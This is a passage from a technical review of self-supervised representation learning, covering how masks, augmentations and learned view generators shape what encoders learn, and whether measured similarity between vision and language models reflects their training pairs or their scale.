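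In an experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, removing the mask reduced the accuracy of a linear classifier from 61.2% to 17.4%. This shows that masking is essential, but not that implicit pairs are the reason. An MAE can't collapse completely, because a constant representation can't reproduce varied pixels, but its representations tend to occupy only a few directions. A more direct test of the link with contrastive learning added a penalty for similarity between unrelated pictures, and linear accuracy rose to 67.5%. Accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network hardly changed (86.9% without the penalty and 86.8% with it), so the penalty may mainly have made the information easier for a linear classifier to use.

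### How the mask determines the content

Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, describe a picture as the product of a hierarchy. High-level variables, such as the kind of animal, influence low-level ones, such as the texture of its fur, which in turn determine the pixels. For every mask, there is a unique smallest set of latent variables $c$ that explains what the visible and hidden parts have in common:

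$$x_{\text{hidden}} = g_1(c, s_1), \qquad x_{\text{visible}} = g_2(c, s_2).$$

Here $s_1$ is specific to the hidden part and independent of both $c$ and $s_2$. The encoder provably recovers $c$ up to an invertible function, as in block-identifiability. The proof assumes that every step of the hierarchy is invertible and that the dimensions of $c$ and $s_1$ are known.

If the mask hides one small patch of a dog's ear, the surrounding patches show the texture of the fur, so the variables shared by the hidden and visible patches are low-level. If it hides the whole head, the network has to infer the kind of animal, a high-level variable, from the body. If only one patch of the ear is visible, it shares mostly texture with its hidden neighbours. The theory therefore predicts that moderate masking is best for learning high-level variables.

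Kong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with five mask ratios. Shape bias measures how much a network relies on shape rather than texture to classify images, and the detection score measures how well it locates objects after fine-tuning.

| Share of picture masked | Linear classification accuracy | Shape bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 0.14 | 30.5 |
| 25% | 53.6% | 0.25 | 32.4 |
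| 50% | 60.1% | 0.25 | 34.9 |
| 75% | 67.4% | 0.26 | 39.7 |
| 90% | 63.0% | 0.20 | 37.2 |

The peak at 75% fits the theory, but masking 90% hurt classification and detection much less than masking 50% did. Nobody knows the true hierarchy behind these photographs, so we can't tell from the scores which variables each network recovered.

Reported accuracy also rose with the width of the masked squares, from 62.6% at 8 pixels to 69.0% at 16 and 73.3% at 32, although the researchers describe a drop at the largest size. Zhang and colleagues similarly conclude from their implicit pairs that raising the mask ratio connects more pictures of the same class, but raising it too far also connects different classes.

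If these accounts are right, two MAEs trained on the same photographs can encode different latent factors because their masks differ. The mask ratio would then play much the same role as the time between video frames.

### Telling the predictor what changed

An encoder can sometimes keep a factor that differs between views. Suppose a colour change shifts an object's hue from $v$ to $v + a$. If the predictor doesn't receive $a$, it can't predict the new hue exactly, so representing hue raises the loss. If it does receive $a$, it can calculate $v + a$, provided the encoder has kept $v$. Supplying $a$ therefore removes the penalty for keeping hue, but doesn't force the encoder to keep it.

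Garrido and colleagues use this idea in image world models. They make a target view by cropping, flipping and recolouring a picture. To make the source view, they recolour the target again, sometimes blur it or remove its colour, and then hide parts of it. The predictor receives the source's representation, the positions of the hidden parts and a description of the changes, and predicts the target's representation.

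To test whether the predictor had learned the effects of the changes, they had it predict the representation of a transformed picture, then ranked 256 candidates by their distance from the prediction. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct candidate, so 1 is perfect. It was 0.00 without a description of the changes and about 0.8 with one, but the description wasn't always enough. With moderate colour changes, blur and colour removal, a 12-layer predictor scored 0.09 and an 18-layer predictor scored 0.79. Stronger colour changes raised the 12-layer score to 0.81.

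The researchers trained one encoder with a weak predictor, which led to an invariant representation, and another with a strong predictor. A linear classifier did better with the invariant representation (74.5% against 67.5%). When they froze the encoders and fine-tuned the predictors for classification, the strong predictor did better (83.3% against 81.3%). This fits their view that a strong predictor lets the encoder keep more information in a less accessible form, although the predictors also differed in depth.

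The factors an encoder keeps therefore depend both on the pairs and on whether the predictor receives a description of how the views differ and can use it. The designer still has to choose which changes to describe.

### What a language model treats as a pair

Balestriero and LeCun show in their Proposition 4 that next-token prediction has the form of a JEPA. Let $h(c)$ be the representation of prefix $c$, and let $w_v$ be a learned vector for token $v$. If $y$ is the token that actually follows, the loss is

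$$-\,h(c)\cdot w_y \;+\; \log\sum_v e^{h(c)\cdot w_v}.$$

The first term pulls the prefix's representation towards the next token's vector, and the second prevents collapse by penalizing high scores for all tokens. The positive pair is a prefix and its continuation. Unlike the JEPAs in the main theorem, this one has different encoders for the two, a network for prefixes and a table of vectors for tokens.

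With enough dimensions, and if every token is possible after every prefix, the best solution satisfies

$$h(c)\cdot w_v = \log p(v \mid c) + b(c),$$

where $b(c)$ depends only on the prefix. The log probability is the logarithm of the positive-pair kernel for the prefix and token, plus the logarithm of the token's overall frequency. The equation determines the representation at best up to an invertible linear map, so two optimal models can still place prefixes at different distances.

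Next-token prediction has an invariance of its own. "Two plus two is" and "Ten minus six is" have nearly the same continuations, so an ideal model should give them nearly the same final representation, even though the numbers differ. Earlier layers can still encode the numbers, much as a contrastive model's backbone can still encode style.

Balestriero and LeCun go further in two arguments they call heuristic. First, a prefix and its continuation share an author's wording and style, so a language model should encode this nuisance. Their proof about nuisance assumes a single encoder, though, which next-token prediction doesn't have. Second, prefixes followed by the same token become implicit partners, like visible patches with the same hidden target. A common word such as "the" could then connect texts about unrelated scenes.

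The Flickr experiment supports the argument about nuisance. The scene explained 0.608 of the next-token model's representation, slightly less than it explained for the encoder trained on masked captions. The experiment doesn't test whether shared next tokens cause the problem.

### Assumptions about the world instead of augmentations

Some identifiability theorems for predictive methods make assumptions about how latent factors change over time instead of about augmentations. Mikulasch and Zenke consider a model that predicts the next latent state from earlier ones, and assume that the prediction errors follow a normal distribution with the same covariance everywhere. If the encoder loses no information about the data and the predictions cover the whole latent space, the best solution recovers the factors up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), even when the predictor is nonlinear.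 The constant covariance limits distortion, because bending the latent space would make the errors spread more widely in some places than in others.

In a simulation of a dot moving along curved paths, a linear readout from the learned representation explained 94% of the variance in position. Models like V-JEPA, a JEPA for video, prevent collapse more crudely, by blocking part of the training signal. That method gave only approximate recovery in this simulation.

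Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove a similar result for LeJEPA, whose loss pushes representations towards a normal distribution. They assume that the $N$ latent factors are independent and normally distributed, and change according to

$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta, \qquad 0 < \rho < 1,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh normal noise. With $N$ outputs, the representation with the lowest loss is a rotation or reflection of $z$. The proof uses the spectral account: pairs preserve linear functions of these factors best, so any curved function raises the loss.

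The theorem assumes that every factor changes in every pair and that all persist equally well, so it has no division into content and style. If some factors persisted much better than others, an encoder constrained only by whitening could learn nonlinear functions of those factors before it learned the rest. The researchers also prove that when factors are independent, with stable distributions and additive noise, only a normal distribution guarantees that every best whitened representation is linear.

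They tested the assumptions on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. Linear recovery reached an $R^2$ of 0.95 when the joint angles followed the normal model, but never exceeded 0.50 when the pairs came from the arm's movements under a trained controller. The controller's movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. But the arm and the camera were the same in both cases, so the difference in recovery came from the distribution of poses and movements.

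The number of outputs also limits what the encoder recovers. In a test with eight latent factors and fewer outputs, it recovered only as many dimensions of the latent space as it had outputs. Klindt and colleagues leave open which dimensions the encoder keeps. In their idealized setting, every choice of dimensions gives the same loss, so two models trained on identical pairs could keep different ones.

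Even with enough outputs, each one may mix several factors. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) separates them by using the fact that different factors affect different observed variables. Suppose one factor affects sensors 1 and 2, and another affects sensors 2 and 3, making four links between factors and sensors. If we replace the factors with two mixtures of them, each mixture affects all three sensors, making six. DSReg searches for the rotation with the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers each factor up to order and sign if no two factors affect exactly the same set of variables and their effects don't cancel.

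This condition can fail for ordinary images. If an object can appear anywhere in the frame, its shape, hue and position can each affect every pixel. All three factors are then linked to the same pixels, so the theorem can't separate them.

### Training DINOv2 without colour changes

The strongest evidence that augmentations matter less than the theory suggests comes from Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*. They retrained DINOv2, which combines matching crops of a photograph with predicting the representations of masked patches. They compared four settings:

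- the original augmentations, including separate colour changes and blur for each crop
- the same augmentations, but with identical colour changes and blur for all crops of a photograph
- crops with random resizing only
- crops without random resizing

The table gives linear classification accuracy on ImageNet after training on 142 million images. It also gives the average cosine similarity, measured in a separate test, between the representations of augmented copies of the same picture.

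| Training views | Accuracy with masking | Accuracy without masking | Similarity of augmented copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 84.0% | 0.69 |
| Shared colour changes and blur | 84.0% | 82.6% | 0.64 |
| Crops with resizing | 83.5% | 82.6% | 0.58 |
| Crops without resizing | 83.4% | 82.1% | 0.56 |

In earlier work on ImageNet's roughly one million images, using resized crops as the only augmentation lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and BYOL's by 13.1. In Moutakanni and colleagues' experiments, the loss was about one point. Applying the same colour changes to both views keeps the variety they add to the data but removes the pressure to ignore them, and this lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset, and that learning to ignore colour is useful but unnecessary.

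This is good evidence against the idea that a model needs colour changes to recognize objects well. It also shows that training on crops alone doesn't inevitably lead to the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues suspected in SimCLR. But it doesn't show that DINOv2 learns the same factors whatever its views. Every setting included crops, so the simplest one is close to model B's scheme. ImageNet accuracy mainly tests for object class, which both colour changes and crops are meant to preserve. The similarity scores suggest that the representations did differ, since models trained without colour changes were more sensitive to augmentations.

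The cropping method also affected some tasks. In models trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger collection of ImageNet photographs, removing random resizing raised accuracy at recognizing traffic signs from 76.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy on logos from 80.8% to 76.9%. The advantage of the original augmentations over crops alone grew from 0.6 points for the smaller networks to 1.5 for the largest, but more training data narrowed the gap.

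## Can the views be learned instead of designed?

Engineers influence which factors count as content when they write augmentations, choose a time window or set a mask ratio. If a network generated the views instead, training might discover the content without anyone specifying it. Most attempts train this generator against the encoder. The encoder learns to match two views of the same picture, and the generator learns to make matching harder by altering them. Ideally, the generator removes shortcuts such as background hue, so the encoder has to learn something else.

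### Why the generator needs a constraint

Let $V$ be the generator, $g$ the encoder and $\mathcal{L}$ the contrastive loss. The objective is

$$\max_V \min_g \mathcal{L}(g, V).$$

Any factor that two views share can help the encoder match them, so the generator can raise the loss by erasing that factor. Without a constraint, the generator could erase all content by turning every picture into the same grey square. The positive-pair kernel would then be 1 everywhere, and the loss would be the same as for guessing. The generator can't raise the loss further, because the encoder can always keep it at that level by collapsing.

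Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, tried a generator that can't blank out the picture. It applies an invertible function to each pixel's three colour values, then uses one of the three resulting channels as the first view and the other two as the second. The original picture can always be reconstructed from the two views together, but the views need not share any information. In most cases, the generator removed too much of the shared information.

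The generator produced better views when it was trained with a few labels. The researchers added a classifier for each view and trained the generator to keep both classifiers accurate on 5,000 labelled photographs. For views based on the red, green and blue channels, accuracy on ten kinds of object was 81.5% with the unaltered channels, 82.4% with the unsupervised generator and 86.0% with the generator trained with labels.

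However, labels help preserve only the factors that are useful for predicting them. Tian and colleagues also made videos of a digit moving over a photograph and chose which factors the paired views shared. The error rate for recognizing digits was 16.8% when the views shared only the digit, but 88.6%, about the same as guessing, when they shared only the background. The best choice of views therefore depends on whether the labels describe the digits or the backgrounds.

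### Viewmaker networks

Tamkin, Wu and Goodman (2020), in *Viewmaker Networks*, instead limit how far a view can be from the original. Their generator, the viewmaker, receives an input $x$ and random noise $\delta$, and outputs a perturbation $P = V(x, \delta)$. The method rescales the perturbation to a fixed size and adds it to the input:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon N\, \frac{P}{\lVert P \rVert_1}.$$

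Here $N$ is the number of values in the input, and the $L_1$ norm $\lVert P \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, so the distortion budget $\varepsilon$ is the average absolute change per value. The viewmaker can spread the changes across many values or concentrate them in a few. Training alternates between updating the encoder to lower the contrastive loss and updating the viewmaker to raise it.

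On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 84.5% with the viewmaker's views at a budget of 0.05, compared with 86.2% with SimCLR's augmentations. The viewmaker came this close even though it can't crop and resize. Random noise of the same size gave only 52.0%, so the adversarial training was necessary.

The viewmaker did better where engineers have less experience with augmentation. After training on speech, the encoder recognized spoken digits with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 63.9% for the better of two sets of hand-made views. But it was less accurate at identifying speakers from the training dataset (88.3% against 97.1%). The researchers also used recordings from sensors that nine people wore during 12 activities, such as running and cycling.

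| Views of the sensor data | Accuracy at identifying the activity |
|---|---|
| Hand-made, with noise | 71.0% |
| Hand-made, without noise | 74.6% |
| Viewmaker, budget 0.02 | 83.0% |
| Viewmaker, budget 0.05 | 87.4% |
| Viewmaker, budget 0.2 | 88.6% |
| Viewmaker, budget 0.5 | 91.3% |
| Viewmaker, budget 2.0 | 9.1% |

At the largest budget, accuracy was close to guessing, as we would expect if the viewmaker had erased everything. The hand-made views came from speech recognition, so the experiment doesn't show how a viewmaker would compare with augmentations an expert designed for these sensors. Borrowed views can do badly in other fields too. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) warns that augmentations from computer vision can distort the structure that distinguishes classes in time series.

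### How the budget chooses the content

A budget determines which factors the generator can erase, even though it isn't defined in terms of factors such as hue or shape. Suppose a grey picture has 100 pixels and two independent factors. One pixel is a mark, either black (0) or white (1). The other 99 are the background, either slightly dark (0.45) or slightly light (0.55). The generator can erase either factor by setting its pixels to 0.5. The table gives the size of each change in three norms. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel.

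| Factor erased | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Background | 4.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

With an $L_1$ norm of at most 1, the generator can erase the mark but not the background, while with an $L_\infty$ norm of at most 0.1 it can erase only the background. Models trained on the same pictures with these two budgets would have no content in common.

With an $L_2$ limit of 0.6, the generator can erase either the mark or the background but not both, which would require 0.71. It does best by choosing one at random for each view, because half of the pairs then lose a different factor from each view and share neither. If it always erased the mark, every pair would still share the background.

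Designers therefore have to choose a constraint instead of a list of augmentations. They have to decide whether a faint change to every pixel counts as larger or smaller than a drastic change to one, and the images don't determine the answer. Other constraints involve similar decisions. For example, *Federated Self-supervised Domain Generalization for Label-efficient Polyp Segmentation* (2025) penalizes the distance between an adversarially altered medical image and the original, which requires choosing a measure of distance.

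A viewmaker's budget is a much coarser choice than a list of augmentations and takes less expertise to set. Tamkin and colleagues used a budget of 0.05 successfully for images, speech and sensor data, and on the sensor data every budget from 0.02 to 0.5 beat the hand-made views.

Many other methods only search among operations that people have already written. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) reviews such searches and notes that they all work "within a fixed operational vocabulary". One method, RandAugment, reduced the search to two settings and matched the accuracy of an earlier search that used far more computation. The review takes this as evidence that the variety of available operations matters more than the search method. Even a recent view generator in *Positive Pair Geometry Matters* (2026) starts with SimCLR's standard augmentations, then creates new views between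 the original image and its augmented copies.

### Learning what to hide

In *Adversarial Masking for Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Siddharth and colleagues (2022) train a masking network to hide parts of an image. Their method, ADIOS, works with SimCLR and similar methods. It first makes two views with the usual augmentations. The masking network then produces $N$ masks for one view. The encoder learns to match each masked version with the other view, while the masking network learns to make this harder.

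Left alone, it could make one mask that hides everything and others that hide nothing. ADIOS prevents this with a penalty that depends on $\bar m_n$, the average value of mask $n$:

$$\min_g \max_M \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathcal{L}^{(n)} - \frac{\lambda}{\sin(\pi \bar m_n)}\right).$$

The fraction without $\lambda$ is 1 when the mask covers half of the image, about 6.4 when it covers 5%, and infinite when it covers all or none of it. The designer chooses $\lambda$, the number of masks, and the augmentations applied before masking.

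ADIOS masks raised accuracy, averaged over three self-supervised methods, from 57.0% without masks to 59.2% on downsized photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Random masks covering 75% of the picture lowered it to 43.7%, although this test left out the decoder that MAE uses with such masks. The benefit also depended on the method. On larger photographs, a version of ADIOS that needs less compute raised BYOL's accuracy from 74.3% to 80.8% but lowered SimCLR's from 77.5% to 76.1%.

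A test with rendered cubes and spheres showed that a mask's position matters as well as its size. The researchers scored a classifier from 0 to 1 on how well it identified the combinations of colour and shape in each picture. Masks that followed the objects' true outlines gave 0.373, and the same masks applied to the wrong pictures gave 0.332. ADIOS scored 0.377 without access to the outlines.

Hand-made views are harder to devise for graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Suresh, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Graph Augmentation to Improve Graph Contrastive Learning*, introduced AD-GCL, in which a network assigns each edge a probability of being dropped. The encoder learns to match the original graph $G$ with the reduced graph $t(G)$, and the objective is

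$$\min_t \max_g \; I\big(g(G);\, g(t(G))\big) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\text{share of edges dropped}],$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which the researchers estimate with InfoNCE. They prove that an ideal encoder keeps at least as much information about a later task's labels as survives in the reduced graph. The guarantee is empty if the generator can destroy all of that information, so $\lambda$ has to keep it in check. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 reduced the share of dropped edges from about 80% to under 10%.

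The choice to drop edges also reflects a belief about which information in the graph matters. Suresh and colleagues point out that many molecular properties depend on small substructures, which often survive the loss of a few bonds. They don't count choosing edge dropping as using domain knowledge, because the generator still has to learn which edges to drop.

On the molecular dataset ClinTox, AD-GCL scored 80.8, compared with 73.3 for dropping the same share of edges at random, where guessing would score 50. On Reddit discussion threads, accuracy was 85.5% against 83.4%. On DD, a set of protein graphs, there was no improvement. AD-GCL ended up dropping almost no edges in these runs, so the final views can't explain the gains. The researchers suspect that the encoder benefited from the changing views earlier in training.

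### Sampling views from a generative model

Another approach uses a network that has already learned to produce realistic pictures from a vector of random numbers. Jahanian, Puig and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Models as a Data Source for Multiview Representation Learning*, draw a vector $z$, add a small random offset $w$, and use the pictures generated from $z$ and $z + w$ as a positive pair. The encoder minimizes an ordinary contrastive loss, with no adversary to push the views towards sharing too little.

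Here the designer chooses the size of the offset. Accuracy peaked at a standard deviation of 0.2 and fell on either side, so this setting acts much like the time between video frames. The differences within a pair also depend on how the generative model's space of vectors is arranged, which its designers and training data influenced.

These learned views worked best when combined with hand-made ones. With a model that generates ImageNet-like pictures, the learned pairs alone gave 28.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and SimCLR's augmentations of generated pictures gave 35.7%. Combining the two gave 42.6%, just below the 43.9% from augmented real photographs. With a high-quality generator of car pictures, the combination identified car models better than training on real photographs did (49.8% against 39.7%).

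*Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)* (Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues, 2026) uses style transfer, which can add rain, snow or fog to a street scene while preserving its layout. The network's content branch learns to ignore these changes, while its style branch learns to represent them by predicting hidden parts of the style representation and by reconstruction. On a weather-recognition test, the style branch scored 97%, the content branch 90% and MoCo-v3, a later version of MoCo, 91%. The content branch's high score suggests that it kept much of the weather information or could infer it from the rest of the scene. Although a generator produces the weather changes, people still decided that weather should count as style.

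### Views that destroy what the encoder should learn

Tian and colleagues argue that good views share only the information that a task needs. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) found in *Feature Dropout* that views can help even when they destroy some of that information. They placed shapes, digits or letters over CIFAR-10 photographs, trained SimCLR with either a viewmaker or the standard augmentations, and tested how well the models recognized both the photographed object and the overlay.

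| Overlay | Object, viewmaker | Object, standard | Overlay, viewmaker | Overlay, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 79.8% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Digit | 69.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Letter | 71.9% | 74.8% | 96.9% | 94.1% |

The viewmaker often made the overlay unreadable, for example by adding pixels to a digit, but left it intact in other views. The encoder still learned to read digits, and recognized the photographed objects better than with the standard augmentations. The researchers conclude that occasionally removing an easy feature keeps it from suppressing the learning of others. On recordings of spoken digits over background noise, the encoder trained with the viewmaker identified 60.8% of the digits and 97.0% of the noises, while the best scores from hand-made views were 53.6% and 47.2%.

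They support this explanation with a theorem about a linear encoder. Each feature has its own correlation between partners, and adding noise to one feature lowers its correlation. If the encoder has partly learned that feature, the next training step improves the encoder's alignment with the other features more than it would have without the noise. The result requires small weights and applies only to features that the encoder hasn't yet learned well.

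An encoder can learn factors that aren't content. The digit doesn't stay fixed within every pair, so by the block-identifiability theorem an encoder with perfect alignment should discard it. But ordinary training doesn't reach perfect alignment, and encoding the digit lowers the loss whenever it survives in both views. The same happens in the example with the $L_2$ budget. If we count an erased factor as 0, the mark and the background each have a correlation of 0.5 between paired views. Neither is content, yet by the spectral account an encoder with two outputs learns both.

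The evidence is limited because the researchers tested a layer before the projection head, where style often survives anyway, and used only four artificial datasets. Still, accuracy on photographs with digits improved by over ten points, which surviving style alone wouldn't explain. Tamkin and colleagues add that the viewmaker's budget indirectly sets how often each feature disappears, so the designer influences this too.

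### Would two generators agree?

If learned views revealed content that the world determines, independently trained generators should preserve the same factors. None of these studies trained two generators separately and compared the factors their views preserved.

The closest evidence is discouraging, because Tian and colleagues report that their unsupervised generator's results varied significantly between runs with identical settings. When it started from red, green and blue channels, the standard deviation in accuracy was 3.2 points, compared with 0.6 when they added labels. Labels made the results more consistent, but they also provided information about what the generator should keep.

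Similar accuracy wouldn't prove agreement either. In AD-GCL, accuracy on classification tasks barely changed across a wide range of $\lambda$, although the generators dropped very different shares of edges. A better test could use rendered objects with known factors, such as those in Causal3DIdent. Researchers could train several viewmakers with different random seeds, then with different norms, and measure how well each factor is preserved in the views and in the encoders. Agreement across seeds would show that the objective has a stable solution, but the results would have to agree across norms to suggest that the content reflects the world rather than the chosen constraint.

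## Does measured similarity between models follow their views or their scale?

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence comes from comparing vision models with language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions, then scored each pair of models on mutual nearest neighbours with $k = 10$. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that in the most similar pair of models, a picture and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated models would share an average of about 0.1 neighbours.

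This comparison can't separate the effect of views from that of scale. Language models all learn by next-token prediction, so their pairing scheme hardly varies, while the better ones tend to be larger and trained on more text. Researchers also disagree about whether the trend is real, because larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they represent.

### How much similarity arises by chance

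Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two such reasons. One is width, the number of coordinates in a representation. Even unrelated representations score above zero on CKA when they are wide and the test inputs are few. Shi and colleagues, who also compared InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss, give the average CKA score for randomly matched inputs as

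$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{m-1}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, which are roughly the number of directions in which each varies appreciably. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated representations score about 0.05 if both effective dimensions are 50, and about 0.29 if both are 300. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance score is $k/(m-1)$ regardless of the representations' width.

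The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models give 1,600, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, then find the highest score over all layers again. They repeat this many times and set a threshold $s_0$ that about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If $s$ is the original score, the calibrated score is

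$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0},\; 0\right).$$

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on fitting a rotation, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no similarity after calibration.

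Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

### Can calibration hide a real trend?

According to Shi and colleagues, calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. The threshold depends mostly on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. If a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35, their calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the order reverses. The larger model's threshold may be higher only because of a very wide-ranging layer that isn't part of the match.

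The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

When they instead compared layers chosen in advance, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. They conclude that it remains an open question whether overall geometry converges.

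These trends are fragile, though. OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 have only three sizes each in this test, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Huh and colleagues' procedure also clips extreme values before comparing representations. Without clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layers reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual nearest neighbours. The neighbour trend persists after calibration, but it can still depend on preprocessing choices such as clipping.

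### Neighbours, trees and distances

Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, added a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. They found each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the test inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration, so they argue that convergence isn't only local.

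A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance, but the researchers couldn't establish that their number grew with model size. Comparing these trees therefore adds little evidence of global convergence.

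The spanning-tree study also tested whether shared links had the same length in both models. It gave each link a weight of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log(d_A/d_B)|}{t}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and $t$ is the tolerance. Stricter tolerances lowered the scores and flattened the trend with capability. But the tolerance that the researchers call moderate is 0.01, at which a 1% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37 and a 10% difference reduces it to below 0.0001. Separately trained models could have quite similar distances and still fail this test.

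Measured similarity also depends on the number of test pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) reported that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on large test sets. Shi and colleagues also found this, with the median overlap for ten neighbours falling from 0.091 on 256 photographs to 0.0085 on 16,384. The chance score fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006. They attribute at least part of the drop in overlap to the fact that a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger set, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions. The overlap was fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set.

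The overlap fell more slowly between two vision models, and hardly at all between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The Pythia models share fine distinctions as well as coarse ones, as we would expect if shared pairs lead to shared representations. But they also share an architecture and a dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs.

### Similarity across datasets

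Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They used CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of models on each dataset, then tested whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The average correlation between datasets was 0.756. Consistency depended mainly on the training objective, and less on architecture and size. Consistency was highest for self-supervised models and lowest for models trained to classify labelled images.

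Consistency measures whether the same pairs of models are always the most alike, so a group of models can be perfectly consistent even if they have little in common on any dataset. Similarity was highest among models trained on images with text. This fits the idea that models trained on the same kind of pairs learn similar representations, since all of these models match photographs with captions. However, only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets, so the effects of the objective and the data are hard to separate. The self-supervised category is also a poor guide to the pairing scheme, because it includes both methods that match crops and methods that reconstruct hidden patches.

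In the same study, accurate models tended to have similar representations on datasets that cover a single domain, such as flowers. On ImageNet, however, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Models can evidently recognize varied objects with different representations, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee convergence.

### Changing only the pairs

Balestriero and LeCun ran experiments to isolate the effect of the pairs. In one, they trained an image encoder on crops of 29,000 Flickr photographs. They separately trained three text encoders of the same size on the photographs' captions, then compared each text encoder with the image encoder on 1,000 new photographs and captions.

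| What the text encoder learned to do | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 0.062 |
| Match masked fragments of one caption | 0.047 |
| Predict the next token | 0.042 |
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.010 |

Scores varied by at most 0.003 from the average across three runs. The untrained encoder scored at chance, so the networks' design can't explain the similarity. To check whether the advantage came simply from having several captions of one photograph together, the researchers also trained the next-token model on pairs of captions joined end to end. Its score rose only from 0.042 to 0.043. The captions helped much more when training pulled their representations together.

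The gap was wider with DINOv2 as the image encoder, where matching different captions scored 0.232, matching fragments 0.132 and next-token prediction 0.122. The comparison somewhat favours matching different captions, because Balestriero and LeCun tuned the training settings only for that method.

A second experiment used about 7,000 video clips with 20 captions each, so it could vary both the image pairs and the text pairs. Image encoders matched crops from either different frames of a clip or a single frame. Text encoders matched either different captions of a clip or fragments of one caption.

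| Image pairs | Different captions | Fragments of one caption |
|---|---|---|
| Different frames | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| Crops of one frame | 0.059 | 0.039 |

The text pairs accounted for most of the difference. The benefit of using different frames was small and reversed in a retrieval test. After fitting a rotation, the researchers measured how often the correct match was among the top five. With text encoders trained on different captions, the rate was 9.9% for the frame-trained image encoders and 10.5% for the crop-trained ones.

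DINOv2, which also trains on crops, was more similar to the crop-trained encoder than to the frame-trained one, by 0.144 to 0.132, and this held in every run. The frame-trained encoder shared more neighbours with the text encoders than the crop-trained one did. The difference in training pairs can explain why each encoder was closer to a different kind of model, which a difference in quality can't easily explain. The effect is small, perhaps because both encoders trained on cropped and recoloured pictures and differed only in whether the crops came from the same moment.

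Comparing models A and B from the running example would be a stricter test, because they use the same photographs and network but entirely different augmentations. Ericsson and Gouk's appearance and spatial models are close to this, but their invariance scores don't show how many neighbours the two models share. Measuring that overlap at several network sizes, and comparing it with the overlap between two models trained on identical augmentations, would show whether the gap closes with scale.

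### Views and scale on web text

Balestriero and LeCun varied views and scale together in their largest experiments, which used texts describing web images. They measured similarity to DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia pictures and captions.

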